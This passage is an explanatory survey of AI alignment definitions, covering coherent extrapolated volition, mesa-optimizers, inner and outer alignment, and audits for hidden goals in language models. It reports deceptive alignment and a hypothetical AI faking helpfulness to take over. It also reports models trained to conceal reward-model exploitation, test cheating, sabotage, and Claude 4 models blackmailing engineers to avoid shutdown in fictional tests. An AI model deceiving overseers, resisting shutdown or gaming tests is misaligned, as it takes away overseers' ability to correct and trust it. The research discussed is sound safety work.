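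The choice of whom to extrapolate raises the same problem as the choice between rules A and B. Humanity can't vote on who gets a vote until someone has chosen the first voters. Yudkowsky started with everyone now alive, partly because he saw no reason to give programmers a larger vote than anyone else, and partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting conditions.

The initial group could later add animals, but it could also remove members. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of people are kind when extrapolated. The other 80% might vote to exclude them or to make them grow up selfish, which he called "a real possibility". A group's approval of itself also proves very little if the group is stable because it expelled everyone who objected.

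Fixed rules might prevent this. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticises CEV as "volitional all the way down", and proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wish could override. An AI following CEV would tell a well-meant lie if it concluded that idealised humanity approved, which this standard would forbid. The paper defends the standard by arguing that almost any set of goals needs these four things to succeed. This argument is more convincing for accuracy, which extrapolation needs anyway, than for a ban on every well-meant lie.

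Yudkowsky had already considered writing a bill of rights into the first version. He guessed that people would probably add one later, but he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote ten himself. He preferred to leave the process alone and perhaps give a judge the power to switch it off. The disagreement is whether to trust the programmers' judgment now or humanity's extrapolated judgment later, and neither choice is neutral.

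Under CEV, the AI is supposed to leave options open where people's wishes fail to converge. This works well for choices like pizza toppings or whether Fred farms or goes to sea, but less well when one person's choice harms someone else. One rule Yudkowsky feared the selfish 80% might choose would let anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. If extrapolated humanity were evenly and strongly divided over that rule, an AI that left the matter to each computer owner would allow the torture, and one that prevented it would be taking sides without the agreement CEV requires.

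## Separating the objective given in training from the goal learned

Even if developers knew exactly what humanity wants, they would still have to get an AI to pursue it. A modern AI gets its goals from training rather than from code that developers write. Developers choose a way to score the model, and the training process adjusts its parameters until it scores well. The third kind of definition concerns two ways this can go wrong. The score may fail to capture what the developers want, and the model may learn to pursue something other than the score.

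### Bottle caps and red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates what people select a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The paper gives a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimizer. Somebody looked for a design that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself does no searching.

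A training process is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible parameter settings for a model, and the rule it uses to score them is the base objective. The model it finds might also be an optimizer, for example if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its own scoring rule the mesa-objective. Hubinger told Filan in a 2021 interview that "mesa" is a Greek prefix and the opposite of "meta". The mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, not a smaller agent inside it.

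Their main example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. It gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent whose goal was to reach red things would earn the same points in these mazes. The two goals would lead to different behavior only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

| Term | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
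| Intended goal | What the designers want | Reaching doors |
| Base objective | The score used in training | 1 for a door, 0 otherwise |
| Mesa-objective | The goal the model searches for ways to reach | Doors, or red things |
| Behavioural objective | The goal the model appears to pursue | Doors or red things, until a new maze separates them |

The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the intended goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the one between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The first is called "outer" because the gap is between the machine-learning system and the people outside it, and the second is called "inner" because the gap is entirely within the system.

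If the agent has learned to seek doors and keeps heading for them in new mazes, it is robustly aligned with the base objective. If it has learned to seek red things, it is pseudo-aligned, because its goal matches the base objective only in the training mazes. It may still be very good at navigating mazes. Hubinger and colleagues worry that an agent's skills might carry over to new situations when its goal doesn't, so that it competently pursues the wrong goal.

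The glossary by Hubinger and colleagues distinguishes further cases. A robustly aligned model may have absorbed the base objective as its own goal, or its goal may "point to" whatever it represents as the base objective. These two cases resemble the assistant who wants to hand out oranges and the one who wants to get H whatever H likes. A model can also behave well only because of a defect, like the anti-rational assistant who wanted to disappoint H and always chose badly. In the most worrying case, which they call deceptive alignment, the model has enough information about the base objective to score highly on it but has a different goal.

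### Which models have a goal of their own

Inner alignment in this sense applies only to models that search. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce such models more often when the task is varied, and gave a simple model of why. Suppose a task has $N$ different situations, each needing its own strategy. Training has a total budget $P$ of optimisation. It can spend part of this budget, $f(x)$, on making a model that does an amount $x$ of searching for itself in each situation, and spread the rest over the $N$ situations as ready-made habits. The optimisation available in each situation is then

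$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With one situation, the best choice is $x = 0.5$, so almost everything goes into habits. With ten situations, the best choice is $x = 5$, which gives 12.5 in each situation, compared with 10 from habits alone. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few fixed rules, but the best programs for chess and Go in 2019 searched through possible moves, though their programmers had built the search in by hand. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model relies on many questionable simplifications.

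They also admit that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer". In a later discussion, Hubinger thought that humans probably count but aren't typical examples, and that a bundle of rules of thumb probably doesn't count unless the rules guide some kind of planning. Inner alignment is therefore vague, because even someone who knew everything about how a model works might not know whether it has a mesa-objective, and researchers usually know much less than that.

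### CoastRunners and CoinRun

Fairly old experiments with video games illustrate the two gaps most clearly. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play the boat race CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it with the game's own points, which players get for hitting targets along the course. Because the same targets kept reappearing, the system went round in circles hitting them. It had learned to do what it was rewarded for, so the mistake was in the reward.

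In experiments from the early 2020s, a CoinRun agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward matched what the designers wanted, since the agent received it for reaching the coin, but the agent learned to do something else. This is a real example of the problem in the red-door maze, with "the right-hand end" in place of "red".

The CoinRun experiment shows a gap between the base objective and the behavioural objective, but it may not show a failure of inner alignment in the 2019 sense. The agent may not have been searching for ways to reach the end of the level. It may only have had a habit of running right, in which case it had no mesa-objective that could differ from the base objective.

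A chatbot's base objective is harder to inspect than a game's score. In the common method that Shen and colleagues describe, people give feedback on a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and the chatbot then learns to score highly with the second model. Because the chatbot may learn to produce gibberish that scores highly, developers subtract points when its answers drift too far from those of the original model. The penalty limits this problem, but the chatbot is still learning from a prediction of what people like, which may differ both from what they actually like and from what the developers wanted.

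### What the survey's definition adds

Shen and colleagues use the two gaps to define alignment, requiring that an AI agent's outer and inner objectives both "align with human values". They admit that this leaves human values unspecified, which they attribute to the social and technical difficulty of the subject. When they discuss language models, they partly specify these values with three goals taken from Anthropic: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But they think these goals are also hard to specify, so perfect outer alignment could be extremely difficult.

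They also give two different standards for outer alignment. They first describe it as making training objectives match human values, then restate this "in other words" as matching the designer's goal. A recommender system that maximises clicks because its designers want clicks meets the second standard but may well fail the first.

A more basic difficulty is that the definition judges the training objective as well as the finished system. Suppose a teacher who wants a pupil to love reading pays £1 for every book the pupil finishes. This is a poor reward, because it favours thin books. But the pupil comes to love reading and would carry on without the money. The reward didn't match the teacher's aim, and the pupil's goal doesn't match the reward, yet the pupil now wants what the teacher hoped for. An AI that turned out like this would fail Shen and colleagues' definition because its training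 objective was wrong. That seems strange, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a model's actions no longer depend on the training objective once training has finished.

Outer alignment is therefore better understood as a property of a training plan than of the resulting AI. Developers also may not need it. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises researcher Alex Turner's objection to the common strategy of capturing what we want in a loss function, training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious but avoidable difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. The example of the pupil supports part of this argument, since it shows that a reward can teach the right goal without describing it. But the teacher was lucky, and developers who rely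 on a flawed reward need some reason to expect the same luck.

### Hubinger's chain of definitions

As more people used the new terms, they began to disagree about what the terms covered. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) defined seven terms and connected six of them in a chain. The seventh, plain "robustness", means performing well on the base objective even in situations unlike those in training. In these definitions, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy for an objective is how an agent with that objective would act if it never made a mistake.

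| Term | What it applies to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment (Hubinger's) | An agent | The optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans |
| Outer alignment | An objective | All models that perform optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned |
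| Inner alignment | A mesa-optimizer | The optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
| Objective robustness | An agent | The optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike its training |

Hubinger connects them by three implications:

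$$\text{inner alignment} \Rightarrow \text{objective robustness}$$

$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{objective robustness} \Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}$$

$$\text{intent alignment} + \text{capability robustness} \Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}$$

Suppose rewarding the maze agent for reaching doors captures what we want. If the agent searches for ways to reach doors, it is inner aligned. It will also behave as if its goal is to reach doors in new mazes, which makes it objective robust. Because the reward captures what we want, the agent is then intent aligned. If it can still find its way in bigger mazes, it is capability robust, and therefore impact aligned. An agent that searches for red things instead is not inner aligned, so the later steps don't follow. An agent that searches for doors but knocks over a visitor on its way through an unfamiliar maze is intent aligned but not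 impact aligned.

The implications hold in only one direction. A model that does no searching can't be inner aligned, but it can still be objective robust and satisfy the rest of the chain. Hubinger also denies that outer and inner alignment are together enough for impact alignment. They guarantee only that the agent appears to have the right goal, and an agent with the right goal can still do harm through incompetence.

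The table describes a policy as impact aligned with a base objective. Impact alignment concerns what "we" would judge to be bad, but a base objective can't judge anything, so the phrase presumably means that the policy does nothing that scores badly on that objective. On this reading, researchers could test inner alignment and objective robustness without settling what humans want.

### Two terms that defined each other

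Hubinger originally called an agent intent aligned if its behavioural objective "is aligned with humans". A reader asked what that meant, since the post explained alignment with humans for agents but not for objectives. Hubinger replied that the definition of outer alignment would work, and changed the text to say that an agent was intent aligned if its behavioural objective was outer aligned. An objective was outer aligned if all the models that performed optimally on it were intent aligned. In the next comment, someone asked whether the two terms were "now defined in terms of each other".

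The definitions of intent alignment and outer alignment were circular in a harmful way. Whether the maze agent was intent aligned depended on whether rewarding doors was outer aligned. That in turn depended on whether the agents that did best by this reward were intent aligned, and the maze agent might be one of them. A recursive definition of powers ends with the rule $m^0 = 1$, but these definitions had no such stopping point. They therefore allowed someone to call every agent intent aligned and every objective outer aligned, or to deny both labels to everything, as long as each objective had at least one model that performed optimally on it.

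Hubinger accepted the point. He thought outer alignment had to refer to intent alignment, so he instead redefined intent alignment to depend on the optimal policy being impact aligned. The reader was satisfied but suggested that the post also define what it means for a policy to be aligned. The obvious definition is that a policy is aligned if an agent following it would be aligned.

After the repair, outer alignment depends on intent alignment, which depends on impact alignment, which depends on what we would judge to be bad. None of these definitions requires knowing already which systems are aligned, so they pass the test of eliminability. But like the 2001 definition of friendliness, they leave open who "we" are and how much we know when we judge. A later reviewer of the post found most of the definitions confusing but thought this one was more or less clear, and that it didn't need to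 be formal because making it formal is the problem researchers are trying to solve. This is reasonable for a research programme, but it means that outer alignment, which sounds like a technical property of a reward function, is no more precise than our judgment of what is bad.

### The other "intent alignment"

Hubinger's intent alignment differs from Christiano's in all three parts of the definition. Christiano looks at a system's motives, and asks whether it is trying to do what a particular person wants. Hubinger looks at the goal the system appears to have, and asks whether pursuing that goal perfectly would lead to anything that humans in general would condemn. The two can disagree in either direction:

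| Assistant | Christiano's sense | Hubinger's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to please H, but buys apples when H wants oranges | Aligned with H | Aligned, if pleasing H perfectly would harm nobody |
| Hands out oranges whatever anyone wants, and H wants oranges | Not aligned | Aligned, if handing out oranges perfectly would harm nobody |
| Does everything possible for a burglar | Aligned with the burglar | Not aligned |

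Both definitions separate a system's goal from its mistakes in pursuing it, as the apple-buyer example shows. But Hubinger's definition would let developers call a model "intent aligned" even if its goal had nothing to do with what its users wanted, as long as that goal was harmless.

In July 2021, the post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* questioned the word "intent" in Hubinger's term. It suggested basing the definition on the mesa-objective, a goal inside the system, instead of the goal its behaviour suggests. This would fit the ordinary meaning of "intent" better, but capability robustness concerns performance on the behavioural objective, so the last step of the chain would need a new condition on how well the system achieves its mesa-objective. Another researcher agreed that intent shouldn't be purely behavioural, but didn't expect strict mesa-optimizers to appear in practice and wanted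 a term that also covered messier, partly competing goals.

### Perfect inference and infinite data

The chain relies on several idealisations, including the behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define "more formally" as the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behaviour. A reader of the 2019 paper objected that this sounds more precise than it is, because nobody has specified what perfect inference would be. It might assume that the agent chooses optimally, or it might allow for biases. It also needs a rule for determining which actions were available and for choosing between goals that fit the training data equally well, such as "doors" and "red things".

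These choices can reverse the conclusion, as they did for the rational and anti-rational assistants who bought the same apples. Hubinger and colleagues recognise the related problem that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap. They expect behavioural objectives to be more meaningful for systems that search. That seems right, but the 2020 post applies intent alignment to agents in general, including ones that may not search.

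One reader asked what distribution the "infinite data" in the definition of outer alignment came from. In CoinRun, endless levels with the coin at the right-hand end would never correct an agent that ran right. If those levels count as infinite data, the agent performs optimally without pursuing the coin, so even a reward for reaching the coin might not be outer aligned. The definition gives the intended answer only if the data include levels where the coin is somewhere else.

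Hubinger clarified that to perform optimally, a model must give the best possible answer to every input it ever receives, both during training and after release. Readers replied that a model will only ever receive a finite number of inputs, so it could meet this standard by memorising the answers. A memorised list doesn't seem to have any intentions. If memorising never counts as intent alignment, then for any objective there is a model that performs optimally but isn't intent aligned, so no objective can be outer aligned.

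Hubinger could reply that a model that always answers correctly will do no harm, however it arrives at its answers. That would make it impact aligned, but intent alignment depends on what the optimal policy for the model's apparent goal would do. A list of correct answers fits many goals, some of which might be terrible if pursued beyond the list. Requiring good answers to every input the model could receive would help, but Hubinger thought that was stronger than necessary and harder to define. He also conceded that a reward function designed for training might not be well defined over the whole world. For example, a rule that gives points for coins may not define a score for most of what happens in a city. He said outer alignment starts to break down as a concept at that point.

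The later reviewer found a similar difficulty in capability robustness, using the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous AI. By Hubinger's third implication, this researcher must lack capability robustness if they are intent aligned, but it is unclear in what way, since they may be excellent at their job. The implication holds almost by definition if "performs well" means never making a catastrophic mistake, but it is false if the phrase means being generally competent, because a competent researcher could still make a catastrophic mistake.

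### A robot that only wants to win at chess

The reader who had asked about aligned objectives also asked how capable a system we should imagine pursuing them. Suppose a robot's only objective is to beat you at chess. A weak robot would just look for good moves, which nobody would object to. A stronger one might realize it can win by drugging your tea. Both have the same objective, so whether that objective is "aligned" depends on whether we imagine the robot with its present abilities or with unlimited ones.

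Hubinger's repaired definition appears to require that an agent be safe even with unlimited ability, because the optimal policy for winning at chess includes drugging the tea if that works. The reader pointed out that this is more demanding than requiring the agent to do no harm with the abilities and opportunities it will actually have. Yudkowsky has proposed a similar standard, the "omnipotence test", which requires an AI to remain safe even if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose.

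Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, doubts that such tests are well defined. There are many ways to make an agent all-powerful, and he sees no reason to expect them all to produce the same "omnipotent Joe", let alone the same omnipotent Coca-Cola company. He suggests asking instead what would happen if a system were improved in a particular way, such as by retraining it or giving it more computing power. The chess robot's makers might be able to investigate that question before an upgrade.

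Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend and that results from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that loses money because it misjudges a share price has made a mistake, like an employee who gives a bad presentation. An AI that tries to do something its designers don't want is more like an employee who steals from the company. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way to distinguish the two and doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. If necessary, he would drop the word "alignment" and talk only about unintended or catastrophic behaviour.

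He then distinguishes two standards. A system is *practically aligned* if it doesn't behave in misaligned ways on any input it will receive, and *fully aligned* if it wouldn't do so on any physically possible input. Inputs must arrive through the channels the designers intended, so tampering with a model's parameters doesn't count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal.

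In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI that manages an electrical grid is supposed to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain kinds of storm. The AI isn't fully aligned, since such storms are possible, but it is practically aligned if none ever happens. The chess robot is fully aligned if no possible input would lead it, with its current abilities, to do anything worse than play chess. It isn't fully aligned if some input would prompt it to improve itself and then reach for the tea. Carlsmith treats preventing misaligned behaviour after the robot's makers upgrade it as a separate problem.

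Full alignment is less demanding than it sounds, because a system can meet the standard by shutting down safely or asking for help whenever it gets an input its designers didn't plan for. It doesn't have to share all their values. A cleaning robot, for example, doesn't need to know anything about their politics. The system also doesn't have to be good, because the standard is what the designers intended. If a designer cares only about making paperclips and builds an AI that always tries to make paperclips, that AI is fully aligned. The standard is underspecified where the designers had no intentions. For example, they may never have considered how a robot should react to an asteroid impact. Carlsmith suggests asking what they would not have wanted in such cases.

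Carlsmith thinks practical alignment is what ultimately matters, but full alignment is safer to rely on because it doesn't require predicting what inputs a system will receive. If the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the right-hand end, it is practically aligned as long as nobody moves the coin.

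## Whether failures can be sorted into outer and inner

CoastRunners and CoinRun suggest that when an AI misbehaves, either its developers rewarded the wrong thing or it learned the wrong thing from a good reward. Rohin Shah, who had defended Christiano's definition, tested this division on a less clear-cut case. In January 2023, he described a quiz in which he had asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether a failure was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous.

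### Two versions of one story

In Shah's story, developers train an AI to write changes to a program. Human programmers check each change and accept it if it is useful, and the AI receives a reward for each change they accept. They never make a mistake during training. After its release, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day accepting changes that only add useless print statements. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment.

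Shah also gave them a longer version, in which the AI noticed it was in training. It wrote useful changes to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while planning to take over the world and build the farms. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment.

These answers conflict because the longer version is the same story with more information. Anyone who thinks the longer version is clearly inner should call the short one inner or ambiguous. Suppose someone hears only the short version and sees a 50% chance that the AI was deceiving its programmers. If deception would make the failure inner, this person can be at most 50% confident that it is outer. To be 90% confident, they would have to put the chance of deception at 10% or less. Shah doubted that the researchers thought deception was that unlikely, though one reader said they had reasoned roughly this way.

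Shah suggested that people say "outer" when a description is about the training process and "inner" when it is about the model's thinking. This fits the answers, but it can't sort failures, because most failures involve both training and the model's thinking. Another reader thought the quiz had partly influenced the answers, since people who had called one story outer would expect the other to be inner. The quiz was small and informal, and the researchers changed their minds quickly when they discussed it. It is stronger evidence that snap judgments about the two terms are unreliable than that careful judgments are.

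### Three ways to sort, with a choice in each

Shah then examined three more careful ways of sorting failures. Each gives a definite answer only after someone makes a choice that the facts don't settle.

One way is to compare the training objective with the goal that the AI's behaviour suggests, much as Hubinger and colleagues compared it with a goal inside the AI. This works for CoinRun because the reward is code that anyone can run on a new level. In the farm story, the reward came from people. The failure is inner if the objective was to write code that a programmer judges useful, because the AI has abandoned that objective, but outer if the objective was to get a programmer to click "accept", because the AI is still pursuing it. The two objectives never conflicted in training, so we have to decide what reward the print statements would have earned. That depends on whether we imagine asking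 the original programmers or the captives.

Shah took this approach partly from *Outer vs inner misalignment*, a post in which Richard Ngo warns that there may be many reasonable ways to extend a reward to a very different environment. One of Shah's readers added that developers can often find out what reward they would have given, for example by asking the people who gave the rewards. But the AI never received that reward, so the reward can't have affected what the AI learned. Shah agreed that this was another reason to be sceptical.

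Another way to sort failures is to look only at the feedback the AI actually received. If the feedback was bad, the failure is outer, and if it was good but the AI behaved badly in new situations, the failure is inner. This suggests a remedy, because developers can correct bad feedback or train on more varied situations. But someone has to decide what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding useful code, both versions of the story are inner, because the programmers never accepted a useless change. If it means rewarding useful code only when the AI wrote it for good reasons, the longer version is outer, because the programmers rewarded a trick. Almost all the researchers said the opposite. The short version becomes ambiguous, because it doesn't mention the AI's reasons.

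The remaining way, also from Ngo, is to ask whether the failure was mainly due to wrong rewards or to inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learning system settle on one rule rather than another when both fit its training data. Ngo suggests asking how much developers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. Shah thought this was an improvement but objected that failures often have no single root cause. Suppose the programmers had wrongly accepted 20 changes out of 10,000, and that either correcting those 20 or adding 500 examples from unfamiliar workplaces would have prevented the farms. The failure then depended on both the wrong approvals and the missing examples, and neither is clearly the main cause.

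How Ngo classifies a failure also depends on the available technology. If developers learn to base rewards on what goes on inside an AI, they can prevent more failures by changing the rewards, so more failures will count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage, because turning an inner failure into one that developers can see and fix is progress.

The longer version of the story can come out either way on all three approaches:

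| Way of sorting | The failure is outer if | The failure is inner if |
|---|---|---|
| By objectives | The captives' clicks count as the reward | The original programmers' judgement counts |
| By feedback | Good feedback must penalise bad reasons | Good feedback only has to reward useful code |
| By main cause | Better rewards could easily have prevented the plan | The AI would have formed the plan under almost any rewards |

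### A way to plan, or a harder problem

Shah concluded that, apart from clean cases like CoastRunners and CoinRun, "outer" and "inner" are more useful for organising a plan than for classifying failures. In such a plan, developers decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the AI still acts badly. Even for planning, he preferred to talk instead about the quality of feedback, the range of training data, and information the model has that its overseers lack. Similarly, Christiano told Filan in 2021 that he didn't think you could generally look at a system and say which part was outer alignment and which was inner. He mostly used the terms for a strategy that tackles the two in turn.

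Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defends the split for systems whose rewards depend only on their outward behaviour. When such a system ends up with the wrong aim, Byrnes calls the failure outer if the system was rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and inner if it was rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. Byrnes calls both versions of the farm story inner, because the AI was never rewarded for doing something its programmers didn't want.

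Shah replied that this sorts failures by feedback and defines "good feedback" as rewarding the right action, whatever the reasons for it. That is a sensible choice for these systems, since a programmer who sees only the code can't reward the reasons behind the action. But Shah expected most real failures to be mixed, and asked how many pieces of bad feedback would make a failure outer.

Byrnes makes only limited claims for the split between outer and inner alignment, thinking that rewarding only outward behaviour is almost certainly a terrible plan and that the two terms lose their meaning once rewards also depend on an AI's thoughts. Inner alignment in Byrnes's sense isn't always good either. Nobody wants an AI to learn to value secretly hacking its own reward system, but an AI that learns this has become better at predicting its rewards, which makes it more inner aligned.

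Alex Turner, in the essay that CHAI summarised, argues that splitting alignment into outer and inner makes the problem harder. Suppose developers want diamonds, and train an AI to make plans that a grader expects to produce many diamonds. If they achieve perfect inner alignment, the AI cares about the grade and not about diamonds. It will look for plans that fool the grader, so the developers need a grader that a much cleverer planner can't fool. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader will have exploitable flaws, and recommends building an AI that cares about diamonds instead.

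Turner compares a reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. The teacher's payments for finished books worked the same way when they led the pupil to love reading.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. The brain has its own reward system, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to maximise its output. One woman with an electrode in her brain came closer to doing so. She spent whole days pressing the button that activated it and neglected her family and hygiene. Turner infers that human values result from failures of inner alignment, and that developers who insist on inner alignment therefore rule out the only process known to have produced such values.

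This is a strong argument against treating inner alignment as necessary, but it is less useful as a guide to what to do instead. The same process has also produced people with cruel values. Turner agrees that the hard problem is controlling what an AI comes to care about through the rewards it receives.

### Exact definitions for classifiers

The split can be exact for simpler systems. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) mathematically defines two forms of alignment for classifiers, which sort inputs such as chest X-rays into classes. A developer chooses a loss function, and training produces a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. A final rule then turns the probabilities into a decision. The system is *externally aligned* if training on the loss function produces a model that, combined with this rule, gives the human the highest expected utility.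 It is *internally aligned* if training on the loss function produces the model that does best on it.

Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to penalise missed cases 99 times as heavily during training. Alternatively, developers can train the model with an ordinary loss function and adjust its probabilities afterwards. If the only possible diagnoses are pneumonia and no pneumonia, and the model gives pneumonia a probability of $q$, the adjusted figure is

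$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}.$$

This turns 1% into 50%, 10% into 92% and 50% into 99%. A doctor who treats every patient with an adjusted figure above 50% therefore treats everyone whose real chance of pneumonia is above 1%.

Autor and colleagues call the weighted training internally misaligned if

$$\text{weighted loss}(\text{ordinary training, then adjustment}) < \text{weighted loss}(\text{weighted training}),$$

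because the weighted loss function has then failed to produce the best model even by its own standard. The weighted training is externally misaligned if ordinary training followed by adjustment gives the human more utility. They trained neural networks five times with each method, on X-rays and on everyday images, giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. These are some of the average results, where a lower loss and a higher utility are better:

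| Class given extra weight | Loss: weighted training | Loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

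Weighted training was internally misaligned in every case. For pneumonia, it was also externally misaligned, since adjusting after training instead gave the human about 6% more utility. For enlarged hearts, the two methods gave the human the same utility to three decimal places, so weighted training was misaligned only internally.

Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between learning what an X-ray shows and choosing what to report. The weights encourage the right choices but weaken the incentive to learn. Once the weights have turned one patient's 10% into 92% and another's 50% into 99%, telling the two patients apart hardly changes the answer, so training gives the model little incentive to learn the difference.

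The precision depends on several assumptions. The human's aims must fit into a table with one number for each combination of diagnosis and disease. The list of diseases must be fixed, every X-ray must have a correct label, and the ordinary loss function must reward honest probabilities. The analysis also leaves out sequences of decisions and patients who differ from those in the training data. These assumptions remove the choices that cause trouble in the farm story, because a formula gives the loss for every possible answer and the classifier can't capture the people who grade it.

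The definitions also leave out motives. Autor and colleagues don't claim that a classifier is a mesa-optimizer, and their classifier counts as internally misaligned just because another training method would have produced a better one. Under Christiano's definition, this would be incompetence. Their test compares only two methods, so it can show that weighted training falls short, but not that the better method achieves alignment.

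### Auditing models for planted goals

Inner alignment is harder to measure in a language model because researchers have no agreed way to find an ordinary model's goal, or to show that it has one. Ngo suggests that a system that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Researchers have therefore planted goals in models and checked whether auditors can find them.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about some fifty quirks of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents said, for example, that reward models give higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. The researchers then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited the quirks, but left out five of them. The model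 began to exploit those five more often too, as we would expect if it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, rather than a separate habit for each quirk.

After the researchers also trained the model to hide its objective, automated questioning almost never revealed it. Inside the model, they found a feature that was active when the model exploited several quirks and when it read the documents about them. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so it isn't specific to the goal.

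This is fairly good evidence that a language model can have something like a goal. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces one, or that this model searches for ways to achieve it, as a mesa-optimizer would. Even a planted goal is hard to sort as outer or inner. If we compare objectives, the failure is outer, because the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting the quirks and it learned to do that. But a hidden, unwanted goal also sounds like an inner failure.

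Three of four human teams found the hidden objective of an earlier model of this kind. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in 2025, reports that an AI investigator given the same task succeeded 13% of the time. The investigator tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this task to develop the investigator, so it might do worse on other tasks.

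*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best extra tool, which produced varied texts for the model to continue. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

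Tools for looking inside the models helped in some cases. With a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without such a tool and 8 of 16 with one. But the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A tool found features related to competitive programming in this model, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming peppier as a conversation goes on, could be habits rather than goals.

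An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose that 10% of models have one (a made-up figure), and that audits find it 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a hidden goal only from 10% to about 6%.

Audits may work better on models that aren't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models.

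### How far alignment training carries over

Researchers can also study the inner gap without finding a goal, by testing how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

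The conversations about cheese fit both values, so they couldn't determine which one a model learned. If the developers wanted a model to value affordability and it became pro-American instead, sorting by feedback would make this an inner failure, because they had rewarded the right choices of cheese. But the developers could prevent it by explaining the reasons for the preferences, which seems more like specifying the goal properly.

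Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated a more serious failure. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from other parts of training, or safety training had not covered situations like these. They concluded that the third was largely responsible, because most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests Claude was using tools and acting on its own. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned from text earlier in training, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. This failure is hard to classify as outer or inner. It could be called outer because the developers left such situations out of safety training, but a lack of feedback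 is different from wrong feedback.

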